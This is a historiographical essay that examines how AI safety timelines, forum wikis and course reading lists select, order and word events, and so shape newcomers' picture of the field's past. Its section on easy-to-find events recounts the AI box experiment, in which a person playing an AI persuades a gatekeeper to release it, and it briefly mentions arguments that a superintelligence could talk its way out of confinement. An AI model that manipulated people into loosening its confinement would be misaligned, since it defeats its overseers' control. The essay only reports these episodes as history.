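# Timelines, wikis and courses as histories of AI safety: how they are compiled and how to judge them

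## What these reference works are and who compiles them

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. People in the field worry most about systems that exceed human abilities, pursue unintended goals and resist correction. A fairly small community took up the subject long before governments did. It gathered around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that three people founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence; LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI; and effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Here, an *insider* is anyone who works in this community, funds it or takes part in it.

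Insiders have written much reference material for one another and for newcomers: chronologies, wikis, a question-and-answer site and course reading lists. None of these works is presented as a history of the field, but a newcomer who reads them learns who the founders were, which texts mattered and when things changed. What the newcomer learns depends on what the compilers chose to list, in what order and in which words. An account of the past conveyed this way is an *implicit history*.

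### The compilers, their money and their readers

The clearest example is Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, a long table with more than 400 footnotes. Each row has a date, a paragraph of details and usually an event type. Summaries of five periods and a list of highlights for each year from 2013 appear above the table. Issa Rice wrote the first version, Vipul Naik later expanded it greatly, and Sebastian Sanchez added graphs. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists it as Rice (2017), with the date July 25, 2017. The abstract there must describe an older version of the page, since it gives November 2022 as the end of the focused coverage, and the compilers have since extended the rows to May 2025.

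That entry names only Rice, which gives him more credit than he claims. In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, he says that he hosts the wiki but wrote only a small fraction of its timelines, and he thinks Sanchez wrote most of them. The wiki's revision history doesn't settle who wrote what in the AI safety timeline either, because Rice likes to work on his own computer and upload his changes in bulk. The smaller steps are in the separate logs of Git, the version-control program he uses. There is similar uncertainty on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, where the revision log of the entry on MIRI shows an editor changing a citation of another Rice timeline from "Rice" to "Rice et al."

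For years, Naik has paid people to write reference pages. In *Looking for Wikipedia article writers*, a recruiting post on EA Forum, he offered to fund timelines of malaria, cholera and influenza. Rice had just finished Wikipedia's timeline of global health and was starting on deworming. Naik thought the work required complex synthesis, though it did not count as original research under Wikipedia's policies, and would save a later researcher several hours of digging. He pays contractors by the task and publishes what he owes them for each one. *Contract work related to topic Data for Vipul Naik* lists a total of $404.10 for 2015 to 2026, including $300 for coding in 2017. That total covers one small topic and does not indicate the cost of the AI safety timeline, for which the compilers provide a separate link to funding information.

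Rice is an insider who currently thinks AI safety is the best thing for him to work on. He built AI Watch, a database of the field's people and organisations, partly because he kept hearing that there were only about 60 AI safety researchers in the world but nobody ever produced the list, and partly to help him decide whether to become one. Naik created the Donations List Website, which tracks gifts by foundations and by individuals, mostly effective altruists, and Rice did much of the programming. These side projects influenced the timeline, which cites a single footnote, to a list of donations by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, 29 times. A compiler who had spent those years on a database of court cases, for example, would presumably have produced a different table.

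Rice argues that a timeline first helps the person who compiles it, who can start out confused, read things in any order and still end up with a chronology. He calls this a kind of due diligence on a topic. The compiler can later use the timeline to look things up. Rice once answered a question about the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in the same community, mostly from a timeline he already had. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* addresses other readers. It supposes that some visitors arrive "aimlessly" and offers sample questions to give their reading a purpose, such as how MIRI's stated mission has changed. It also lists questions that its table cannot yet answer, including when some of the big donations arrived.

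The forum wikis have more contributors and less of a single plan. LessWrong has had a wiki since 2009, and in 2020 its staff merged it with the forum's tagging system, so an entry is now usually a *tag page*, with a definition of a topic followed by the posts that users have filed under it. EA Forum followed in 2021 with a wiki on the same pattern, whose main early editor was Stafforini, the bibliographer. The log of its MIRI entry shows edits by a "Pablo" in May 2021 and by a "Leo" from January to July 2022. Both wikis serve people who are already on the forum and want to know what a word means or what else to read about it. Nonprofits run the two sites (Lightcone Infrastructure for LessWrong, the Centre for Effective Altruism for EA Forum), and both have taken grants from Open Philanthropy. EA Forum's *machine intelligence research institute* reports that MIRI had received over 14.7 million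 dollars from the same funder by July 2022. Nothing suggests that the figure is wrong, but it matters a little to a reader that the people who keep the record and the people in it share a source of income, which is not so for a timeline that Naik pays for himself.

AISafety.info is for readers who have never visited either forum. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started the project under the name Stampy, and the site opened to the public in 2023. Volunteers and paid editors write short answers to questions that curious or doubtful newcomers are likely to ask. AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) is an introductory course that organisers in Cambridge, England, began in 2021 with a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what human minds can do.) BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that grew out of the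 effort, later took over the course. Participants read a few set texts each week and discuss them in small groups, so these texts have assigned readers, unlike wiki entries.

### How a list can be a history

A table of dates is more than raw material for a history, according to Hayden White, an American theorist of history. His "The Value of Narrativity in the Representation of Reality" (1980) distinguishes three forms. Annals only list events under their years. White's example was the Annals of Saint Gall, whose compiler recorded a hard winter, a duke's death and a flood one after another, left many years blank, and entered the battle of Poitiers in 732 without marking it as more important than the other entries. A chronicle follows a central subject in order but breaks off in the chronicler's own time, without a conclusion. A narrative has an ending that gives the earlier events their meaning.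 Since real events do not come with endings, White held that whoever supplies one is also making a moral judgment. He regarded annals and chronicles as other ways of conceiving what had happened, not as failed narratives.

Three events from the field's past will do for an illustration.

> *As annals.* 2000: the Singularity Institute begins. 2006: the blog Overcoming Bias begins. 2013: the institute takes a new name.

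> *As a chronicle.* In July 2000 Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to create a friendly, self-improving AI. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky wrote for it. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Told as a narrative, the history begins with three people who set out to build a friendly superintelligence. Hardly anyone understood the danger, so one of them explained it on a blog until he had an audience. The institute then dropped "Singularity" from its name and took a more sober one, suited to a research body. By then, a fringe cause had become a field.

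All three versions are faithful to the dates. The chronicle adds people and purposes, and the narrative also claims that each event led to the next and that the institute matured. A less friendly writer could use the same dates to describe a group that set out to build a superintelligence, failed, turned to blogging and rebranded. Readers can't use the annals to choose between these two narratives.

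The insiders' works contain all three forms, sometimes on one page. In Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, the founding of the institute gets one sentence between other entries, much as it might have in the annals of Saint Gall. The AI safety timeline has a fuller row for the same event, with the founders, the mission and a note that the mission would change in 2007. Above that table, the period summaries have titles that give the periods a direction, such as "Mainstreaming of AI safety, separation from transhumanism". (Transhumanism is the movement for enhancing human beings through technology.) MIRI goes furthest on its own "About" page, where it says that Yudkowsky's blog posts led to the creation of LessWrong.

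Individual rows can also interpret events. The MIRI timeline's row for September 14, 2000 records the first copy of the institute's website in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and treats it as the site's launch and the institute's "formal entry into the public discourse" on AI safety. The evidence for both claims is that a web crawler visited the site. The summaries are even less reliable on plain facts. The summary at the top of the MIRI timeline lists Yudkowsky as the founder of Overcoming Bias, whereas the AI safety timeline, on the same wiki, lists Hanson. The MIRI summary also dates the institute's change of name to 2012, while MIRI's own page and the EA Forum entry date it to 2013. These errors, if they are errors, are small, but a reader in a hurry reads the summary and skips the table.

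The compilers know that readers want a story. In December 2024, Vipul Naik reviewed his own wiki's timeline of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and complained that someone who read only the timeline would not learn why MIRI changed its focus around 2023 (Vipul, 2024, *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). He thought ChatGPT had changed everything around the institute and wanted the page to mention this, perhaps in the summaries. In the summary for 2023 onward, the spread of language models now drives MIRI "to refine its focus". This change, presumably made in response to his review, gave the page a cause, although nobody had found a new event. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline coherence and editorial vision* similarly advises writers to consider the story that emerges when someone reads a timeline from top to bottom.

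Even a bare list without summaries makes a claim about what mattered, because its compiler chose what to include. An insider who reads the line about Overcoming Bias already knows what came of the blog and can supply the connection, but a newcomer has to infer from the line's presence alone that an economist's blog belongs in the history of AI safety.

### The claim to test

The AI safety community teaches its newcomers an official past only if compilers select what to include, their selections agree, and newcomers absorb the result. This supposed past, called the *standard narrative* here, is the sequence of founders, texts and turning points that newcomers would learn if the reference works agreed and their readers believed them.

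Compilers choose which events to include. Timelines Wiki gives general advice on this in *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines*, and its editors say in *Representativeness of events in timelines* that they don't guarantee the recorded events are a fair sample. It is unclear whether the omissions are biased in some direction. Checking requires the compilers' rules, the rows they wrote or left out under those rules, and an independent list of what they could have included. The compilers' good faith doesn't settle the question, because an honest compiler with a database of grants will still write many rows about grants.

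Judging how much agreement between these works counts for requires tracing where each got its material. Two works that name the same founders support each other only if neither took the names from the other, which is not a safe assumption in this field. Rice has written for both the LessWrong wiki and his own, and the EA Forum entry on MIRI recommends both the LessWrong entry and Rice's timeline as further reading. Disagreements need similar care, because even within Timelines Wiki, its editors warn, two timelines by different people may follow different standards. An event can therefore be missing from one of them for reasons unrelated to anyone's view of the past.

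Finding out whether newcomers absorb any of this requires surveys, interviews or tests, preferably of the same people before and after they use a work, because someone may already know the names of Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom from a podcast. Visitor counts are a poor substitute. The compilers picture two different kinds of reader. In their editorial advice, they assume that most people read a timeline in order, from the top. But they also provide sample questions on the MIRI page that involve sorting the table by type of event and picking out the conferences, which gives visitors a list of Singularity Summits without a narrative.

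## Choosing where the story starts and where its periods break

In the AI safety timeline on Timelines Wiki, the table begins in 1630–1650 and the highlights by year begin in 2013. The table's first entry is the Golem of Chełm, a clay giant of Jewish legend who follows orders to the letter and becomes unmanageable. The next two are Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Samuel Butler's essay "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), which suggested that machines might eventually replace humans as the dominant form of life.

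Rice once announced the timeline on the community's forums in a post that contained only these highlights. A reader who had not opened the linked table asked why Rice had started in 2013, since the earlier events were arguably the interesting ones. The reader was thinking of the founding of MIRI and the mid-twentieth-century speculations about intelligent machines by the mathematicians Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I. J. Good. One of the compilers replied that the full table covered a longer period, and that the yearly highlights began in 2013 because enough seemed to have started happening each year around then.

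The rows support this. Between 2000 and 2012 no year has more than four rows of its own, and 2007 and 2012 have none. The count then rises to six in 2013, twelve in 2014 and twenty in 2015. But the counts also reflect what the compilers looked for, which readers easily forget. In December 2017, when the rows up to 2002 took up a fifth of the table, Evan Sandhoefner tweeted a screenshot of them as evidence of how fast progress in AI safety was accelerating.

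For selected years, the same page also records how many results Google Scholar gave for "artificial intelligence safety", a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events. The number rose by 27 percent from 2010 to 2012, 15 percent from 2012 to 2014, 16 percent from 2014 to 2016 and 37 percent from 2016 to 2018. These figures show no break in 2013, but they are a poor measure, since the search also gave 683 results for 1980 and must therefore catch many papers that merely contain the words.

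### Rows about the time before the field existed

Timelines Wiki's editors call rows about the time before a timeline's subject existed *prelude rows*. They tell writers that inclusion criteria constrain these rows least, because hardly any event from that time is essential to a timeline. Prelude rows therefore depend more on the compiler's taste than any others do. They also shape how readers see the rest of the timeline, since anyone who starts at the top reads them first. The editors find them hard to write early on and recommend returning to them as the timeline grows.

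The editors' favourite example is the timeline of Bay Area Rapid Transit, the San Francisco rail system. It has an early row on Emperor Norton, a local eccentric who issued a proclamation about a tube under the bay long before anyone built one. A surprising row like this is welcome if the reader can see afterwards why it is there. The editors suggest including such early visions, events that created a need for the thing (a growing population, say), feasibility studies, and episodes from the lives of its champions. They warn against hagiography but think some account of Yudkowsky's life before MIRI helps a reader of the MIRI timeline.

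All 23 of the timeline's rows before 2000 are about a legend, a film or something that somebody wrote. The compilers label nine of them as fictional portrayals and fourteen as publications. None records anyone building a computer, automating a factory or losing control of a machine. A newcomer who reads the rows in order gets the impression that writers handed down an idea for centuries until three people founded an institute to act on it. A compiler who began with early computers or industrial accidents would have presented AI safety as a response to machines.

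Even the first date, 1630, is a choice, because golems are older. There is one in the Talmud, and the rabbi of the Chełm legend died in 1583. Readers can also interpret the same precedents in opposite ways. Under *Frankenstein*, Timelines Wiki cites a 2014 *Guardian* article by Alan Winfield, who went from the Golem to Frankenstein's monster to Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, much as the table does. Winfield argued that people are fascinated by an old story, and the headline denied that AI would turn into a Frankenstein monster. Burden et al. (2023) also start from Shelley, Butler and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but regard the problem of aligning AI with human aims as a refinement of their concerns. The rows can't settle whether the old stories are early warnings or a recurring fear, but opening a table of AI safety with them favours reading them as warnings.

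### Where the early rows came from

A *source chain* is the line of works through which a claim reached a page, each copying or citing the one before. Footnotes let a reader follow some of these chains. As of May 2026, 16 of the 23 early rows have at least one footnote. Six rows cite footnote 7, Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a list of early ideas about AI risk that he posted on LessWrong while he was running MIRI. Three rows cite footnote 17, his 2013 post on MIRI's blog, which lists earlier work on the topic. Two more rows cite other posts by him. The row on the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge cites LessWrong's *History of AI risk thought*, a wiki entry that summarises Muehlhauser's series.

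| Where the footnotes lead | Subjects of the rows | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline (note 7) | Butler, von Neumann, the novel *Colossus*, *Other Worlds than Ours*, Lukasiewicz, the novel *The Adolescence of P-1* | 6 |
| His 2013 post for MIRI (note 17) | Moravec (1988 and 1998), Whitby | 3 |
| Other posts by him | Turing, Fredkin | 2 |
| LessWrong's entry, from his series | Vinge | 1 |
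| Other sources only | *Frankenstein*, Wiener, Good, Waldrop | 4 |
| No footnote | the Golem, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", "With Folded Hands", *The Terminator*, *Robots and Empire*, Kurzweil | 7 |

So twelve of the sixteen rows with footnotes trace back to Muehlhauser's reading, and of these only the Turing row also cites someone else. The true share could be higher, because *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that gave English the word "robot", and "With Folded Hands", a story about robots who smother people with care, have no footnote but are on his list. It could also be lower, because a compiler may find a work independently and then cite the most convenient page about it.

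None of this makes a row false. Butler's essay exists, and anyone can read it. The compilers also seem to have checked details. They date *R.U.R.* to 1920, when it was published, whereas Muehlhauser gives 1921, the year of its first performance. LessWrong's entry swaps the years of Vinge's article on the singularity and his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and the compilers did not copy the mistake. They did lose a surname: the author of *Other Worlds than Ours* is Cade in Muehlhauser's list and Cecil Maxwell in theirs. (He was Cecil Maxwell Cade.)

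Timelines Wiki also differs from Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* in which works it includes. Muehlhauser wanted the first appearance of each important idea, so he left out Turing's 1950 paper because it only concerned the possibility of AI. When a reader proposed *The Terminator*, he asked which new idea it had contributed. Timelines Wiki has rows for both. It also has rows for ten of the fourteen works with their own entries in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The other four are by Turing or Good. In 1951 Turing wrote that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In 1959 Good described an "explosion" in which machines design better machines, and thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he explained why switching off the power might not work and proposed an association to study the matter.

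These omissions change the story considerably. The wiki includes Turing's test of machine intelligence but not his warning. On the wiki, Good "originates" the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, although the compilers' main source for the period quotes him describing one in 1959. The compilers say they tried to be as comprehensive as possible about important fiction and speculation for the years before 2000. The omission of these four works counts against that claim, and the compilers' list of what is still missing includes "maybe more" from the 2013 post.

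Because of this dependence, a gap in Muehlhauser's reading can become a gap in several reference works. If his list, LessWrong's entry and Timelines Wiki all include Butler, that amounts to roughly one independent judgment that Butler belongs. In 2012 a commenter called Dmytry complained that the list was already "cherry picked" because it left out everyone who doubted such scenarios. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised them before 1993. Dmytry answered that nobody bothers to refute a view before it becomes popular; people simply voice other opinions. Muehlhauser's request was fair for a list of arguments, since he could hardly add criticism that nobody had written. But a newcomer can't tell from the list's thirteen dates how few people held such views in any of those years.

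### Precursors and Skinner's objection

A *precursor* is an earlier author whom a compiler includes because their writing resembles later ideas, whether or not it influenced them. The row for May 6, 1960 gives the title of an article by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and then reports what later readers said about it. Jonah Sinick noted similarities to Yudkowsky's thinking in 2013, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell wrote in 2016 that Wiener had stated the problem of AI risk clearly. The row's only summary of that problem is in Dafoe and Russell's words, which include "optimization process", a term from the field's vocabulary and not Wiener's.

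Historians of political thought used to do the same with their classics, and Quentin Skinner attacked them for it in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). He argued that searching for "anticipations" of later doctrines produces a "non-history" that credits writers for their clairvoyance. His example was the praise of Marsilius of Padua for a "remarkable anticipation" of Machiavelli, who wrote almost two centuries later. A historian who searches old books for a finished doctrine ends up writing as if earlier authors had been trying to reach it and some had failed. Skinner held that a description of what a writer was doing must be one the writer could have recognised. Wiener died in 1964, fifteen years before Yudkowsky was born, so he could not have recognised his work as an attempt to anticipate Yudkowsky.

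Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed what many people of his day believed, that a machine can only give back what its makers put in and that humans can step in whenever they like. He pointed to a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He also argued that a machine may act faster than people can understand it, so their criticism may come too late. In the Cold War, he expected learning machines to help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules might win on points in a way that destroyed the nation.

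Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt because he can't sell the bottles, whereas in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment a superintelligence turns the world into paperclips. Readers who know Bostrom's version will still want to call Wiener's a precursor. Wiener had his own precursors, which would make a different prelude from the wiki's: the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie in the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", all tales in which magic gives people exactly what they ask for.

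Sinick (2013), in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, claimed only a "strong overlap" between Wiener's paper and themes on LessWrong. He was reading Wiener for a MIRI project, and he reported in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* that Wiener also feared automation would put people out of work, a position Yudkowsky had just written a piece against. Timelines Wiki includes only the point on which Wiener and Yudkowsky agreed, as Skinner would have predicted.

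It is easy to infer influence from similarity alone. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* says that Wiener's concerns "no doubt influenced" those of his successors. There is some evidence that he influenced Russell, who cited him, but Sinick's comparison is not evidence that he influenced Yudkowsky. The compilers also left out a line of influence that is easy to prove, from Butler to Wiener to Versenyi. Wiener discussed Butler's prediction at the start of his article and returned to it when he compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient. In 1974 Versenyi tried to solve what he called Wiener's "slave paradox", in a passage that Muehlhauser copied into the comments under his timeline. The wiki has rows for Butler and Wiener but does not connect them.

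Skinner's critics think that he asked too much. Mark Bevir, in *The Role of Contexts in Understanding and Explanation*, accepts the study of an author's linguistic surroundings as useful advice but denies that understanding a text requires it. Robert Lamb's *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism* takes issue with the claim that past works cannot be read as contributions to lasting debates. A compiler has a more practical reply. When Wei Dai, a regular on LessWrong, doubted that this kind of history was worth Muehlhauser's time, Muehlhauser answered that it could reduce hero worship and show how often people come to such conclusions independently. (The first hope did not quite come true. Readers of his companion post, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, objected that living people such as Yudkowsky appeared in it like figures from a school history textbook.)

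Resemblance does seem worth recording for that purpose, provided the compiler also records what is known about influence. Wiener had read Butler, so the two of them are not independent discoverers. The legal scholar Richard Posner, who discussed the risk in 2004, might be, and his row on Timelines Wiki quotes Muehlhauser's judgment that Posner's analysis seemed independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. With the same care, the Wiener row could read:

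> *May 6, 1960.* Norbert Wiener argues in *Science* that learning machines may act faster than people can understand and correct them. He takes up Samuel Butler's warnings and imagines a machine that wins a war game but loses the country. In 2013 Jonah Sinick notes that Wiener's views resemble Yudkowsky's on AI risk. It is unknown whether Yudkowsky had read Wiener.

Copying can make the problem worse by dropping references. Muehlhauser described *The Adolescence of P-1*, a 1977 novel, using the terms "convergent instrumental subgoals" and "treacherous turn". He cited Bostrom after each term, though Bostrom's book containing the second had not yet been published when Muehlhauser wrote. The wiki's row quotes the sentence without the citations, so a newcomer can't tell from it that the terms appeared more than thirty years after the novel.

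### The five periods

In the "Big picture" table, the first of the five periods lasts until 1950 and is titled "Fictional portrayals only". The page's own rows contradict that title, because Butler's essay and von Neumann's 1948 lecture on self-reproducing machines both predate 1950 and neither is fiction. The longer description beside the title reads "most" instead. In the second period, from 1950 to 2000, scientists join the novelists. This break is based on the speakers' profession, and the scientific speakers named are Good, Vinge and the programmer Bill Joy. Wiener is missing from the summary, although he has a row further down.

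The break at 2000 makes organisations central. The third period starts with the Singularity Institute and is titled "Birth of AI safety organizations", although the institute's purpose until 2006 was to build a friendly AI. At this point the summary leaves out people who worked outside such organisations. Mitchell Waldrop called for a "theory and practice of machine ethics" in 1987, academics held a symposium on the subject in 2005, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines* in 2008. The timeline has rows for all three events, but its summary doesn't mention machine ethics.

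The compilers also describe these years as closely tied to transhumanism, and the next period as a separation from it. But the prelude doesn't show where the tie came from. According to Muehlhauser, many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public first appeared on a mailing list started in 1991 by the extropians, a group of transhumanists. The table has no row for the list before 2000. One reason may be that the list's early discussions were private by agreement, which leaves a compiler with little to link to. As a result, transhumanism appears in the table mainly as something the field would outgrow.

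"Mainstreaming of AI safety" begins in 2013, the year the institute became MIRI. MIRI was then turning away from the mainstream, having announced in April 2013 that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics, but a newcomer could easily take the renaming for the cause of the mainstreaming. Other rows suggest later starting dates. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and MIRI's Nate Soares called a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 the turning point at which leading academics began to take an interest. The table lists no grants from the period's two key funders, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, before the summer of 2015. Timelines Wiki's separate MIRI timeline splits 2000–2012 into shorter periods and makes 2006–2009 the years in which the modern rationalist community formed.

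The last break is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The period that follows is called "Explosion of AI in the public consciousness", a title about AI rather than AI safety. From here on the community responds to events, as companies race, the public worries, an open letter calls for a pause and governments set up institutes. Few people would dispute that ChatGPT changed things, but this break is based on public attention, whereas the earlier ones are based on a profession, an organisation and a reputation. The criterion changes each time, and using a single one would give different periods. Counting only organisations would remove 1950, and counting only money would move the 2013 break to 2015 or 2016.

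### The same years divided by method

None of the five summaries mentions a technical method for making AI safe. The highlights from 2013 to 2023 name two research papers, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and ARCHES (2020), and both mostly set out problems to work on. The compilers are aware of the gap, since their list of what is missing includes when the different approaches to alignment appeared. Here is one way to draw the table so that it answers that question.

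| Time period | Development summary |
|---|---|
| 1942 to 2000 | Rules and confinement: writers propose laws for robots, locked rooms and off switches, and others explain why these would fail |
| 2001 to 2015 | Design on paper: researchers try to work out safe goals for a superintelligence before anyone can build one |
| 2016 to 2021 | Experiments: researchers study safety problems in small learning systems |
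| 2022 onward | Language models in use: companies train models on human judgments, measure their abilities and promise to hold back dangerous ones |

The story now starts with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics (1942), as the first proposal in a long argument rather than one more fictional portrayal after *Frankenstein*. The first period also includes Good's doubts about the off switch and Vinge's 1993 argument that a superintelligence would talk its way out of confinement. That Timelines Wiki omits Good's 1970 paper is therefore more serious than it first seemed.

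Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI", a design document that the Singularity Institute published in 2001, replaces the institute's founding as a break. The 2013 break moves to 2016, because MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013 was still work on paper. In 2016 "Concrete Problems", by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and others, asked how present-day learning systems might go wrong. The leading figures also change at that point, from a blogger and a philosopher to people who train models.

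The largest difference concerns ChatGPT. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, with Christiano as first author, published a way to train a system on people's choices between pairs of its behaviours. OpenAI later used a later version of this method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite. In the wiki's five periods, ChatGPT appears as an outside event that affected the field. A history divided by method would show that safety researchers contributed to the product that drew wide attention. The wiki's rows for 2017 include AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from DeepMind, but not the paper on human preferences.

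My four periods have faults too. They overlap badly, since people went on designing goals on paper after 2016, and a specialist in looking inside neural networks would want a separate break for that work. They also leave out nearly everything about money and politics. In March 2017, three months before the paper on human preferences, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Timelines Wiki lists the grant but not the paper, and a table of methods would do the reverse, so a reader who wonders whether the money had anything to do with the method needs both.

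## Deciding which events get an entry and how to word it

The $30 million grant has a row and the paper on human preferences has none, largely because of how compilers find events. Timelines Wiki's editors describe the work as organic, meaning that a writer reads about the subject, adds dated events, follows references, runs some searches and keeps reading. Hardly any writer starts from a complete list and picks from it, which is practical only for a small subject. For example, the compiler who covered the publications of Carl Shulman, a researcher in the field, tried to list everything that wasn't trivial.

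A writer soon finds more events than a table can hold and then needs *inclusion criteria*, which are stated or tacit rules for which events get a row. In its general advice, Timelines Wiki warns that some kinds of event, such as staff joining and leaving, a foundation's grants or a person's blog posts, are easy to collect in bulk and then bury everything else. One remedy is a threshold. In August 2022, the wiki's timeline of the Gates Foundation included individual grants only if they were for $50 million or more. Another is to move events to a separate table, as the editors did with versions of the Bitcoin software. They advise writers to consider stopping at 300 rows and to treat 500 as a soft upper limit, because readers, browsers and wiki software all struggle with more. As of May 2026, the AI safety timeline has just under 300 rows.

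The editors also want rows that an organisation would never put in its own history. The MIRI timeline has one on an embezzlement of $118,803 that came to light in 2009. Other candidates are small "firsts", such as the day an organisation registered its website. With books, the editors recommend looking for events that several sources mention, since an author may tell an anecdote just to make a point. They add that a book can omit an event because its significance became clear only after publication.

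The wording comes last. Timelines Wiki's *Detail construction for full timeline in timelines* says that a reader should be able to understand a row without its neighbours, links or footnotes. One reason is that readers can sort the table by any column, which might separate a row from the one it relied on. The writer reports the event in the present tense, explains who the people are and what they wanted, and uses "would" for later consequences. Each fact should have a footnote. Writers should also be careful with advocates' own pages. The charity evaluator GiveWell quoted *Half the Sky*, a book that recommended GiveWell to donors, but reviews showed that the book had also recommended Charity Navigator, which GiveWell had criticised. A fair row would mention both recommendations.

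### Events that are easy to find

The editors acknowledge the main weakness of this procedure, which is that events that are easy to find and have definite dates, such as the founding of an institute, appear more often than others. The gradual replacement of "friendly AI" by "AI safety" and "AI alignment" is still on the AI safety timeline's list of missing items, with the comment that it is hard to pin down as an event.

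The same list mentions further results of the AI box experiment, "but unfortunately no dates". In this experiment, Yudkowsky played an AI that tries to talk a person into releasing it. The table has three rows on the experiment, from 2002 and 2005, and in each the person releases the AI. In a 2008 essay, "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!", Yudkowsky wrote that he had played three more rounds, winning the first and losing the other two. A newcomer who reads only the table will conclude that he always won.

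More activity can even lead to fewer rows. The wiki's example is two American think tanks. The Niskanen Center had published a handful of policy reports and articles, so the compiler of its timeline added all the major ones. The Ludwig von Mises Institute had published hundreds of books and thousands of articles, with no clear sign of which were important, so its compiler left out publications altogether in the first round of work. A reader comparing the two tables would think the Niskanen Center had published more.

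Editors also add events for years that seem to have too few. A July 2017 note on the MIRI timeline lists sparse years, including 2003 and 2007 with one event each and 2008 with three. By January 2026 those years had three, seven and six rows. Because the number of rows depends on editing as well as on what MIRI did, the page lists as unanswerable the question of whether MIRI did more in 2010–2013 or in 2014–2017.

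The wiki has no formal test for any of this. Writers add every event they can think of, ask experts what they have missed and merge other people's lists. The editors claim only that a person is probably better off with a timeline than relying on memory, and that seems right.

### The 25 rows for 2017

The AI safety timeline on Timelines Wiki had 25 rows for 2017 as of May 2026.

| Event type | Rows | Subjects |
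|---|---|---|
| Funding | 9 | Seven Open Philanthropy grants, a donation of about $5 million by Jaan Tallinn, gifts from people who got rich on cryptocurrency |
| Publication | 7 | Two reports on global risks, two pieces of career advice, a survey of AI experts, an essay by Yudkowsky, a review of the year's literature |
| Project | 4 | A set of charitable funds, the database AI Watch, a research programme on AI governance, a prize |
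| Opinion | 2 | Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg |
| Conference | 1 | The Asilomar conference |
| Organization | 1 | The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| No type | 1 | DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds |

None of the seven publications is a technical paper on making AI safe. The only technical safety research in the year's rows is the one item without a type. The June paper, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", is missing, and it isn't on the list of missing items either. The compilers knew of its first author, Paul Christiano, since they have a row for a question-and-answer session he held online in 2021. Meanwhile, the AI Watch row records the day Issa Rice saved the first code for his own database, a date few other compilers would have known or looked for.

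The page's stated rules explain much of this. Most Open Philanthropy grants in AI safety get a row, though the compilers may omit small ones. For texts since 2000, the compilers say they have been more selective, looking for commentary that was notable or that changed the conversation in some community. No rule mentions research papers. Grants are also easy to add, because six of the seven rows cite the same list of donations.

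One reason to include so many grants is that money shaped the field. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley launched in August 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington began in 2019 with $55 million. The grant to OpenAI also gave Open Philanthropy influence, because Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Without the grants, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations appeared after 2015. The OpenAI row is therefore justified, but it gives only the amount and "general support" and leaves out the board seat.

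It is a weaker reason for the other six grants. The seven total a little over $40 million, of which OpenAI received about three quarters. Yale's grant of about $300,000, a hundredth of OpenAI's, also has its own row. A threshold of $1 million would leave five of the seven. The Gates Foundation threshold would leave only one Open Philanthropy grant in the whole table, the one for $55 million.

Papers are also well documented, with dates, authors and permanent copies, so documentation doesn't justify favouring grants. Every December from 2016 to 2021, a writer called Larks reviewed the year's research on the EA Forum, and the compilers describe the 2017 review as covering all the published work of the prominent organisations. They gave the review a row but left out the papers it covered, while they entered grants individually. The reason may be the one that kept the Mises Institute's books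 out of its timeline. Open Philanthropy made only a handful of grants that year, while researchers wrote far more papers than anyone wanted to enter, and it wasn't yet obvious which would matter. Outsiders saw the importance of the preferences paper only when ChatGPT appeared, and by then the rows for 2017 were old. The compilers' warning about books therefore also applies to the papers missing from their own table.

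The wiki's general advice would support cutting some of the funding rows. For an organisation's timeline, it recommends listing only donations that are large enough to affect the organisation or otherwise significant, and leaving the complete record to Vipul Naik's donations website. The year 2021 is a more extreme case than 2017, with 11 of its 22 rows about funding. Readers can check this by sorting the table by event type, which also gives a better idea of the compilers' interests than the summaries at the top.

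### Missing and misdated rows

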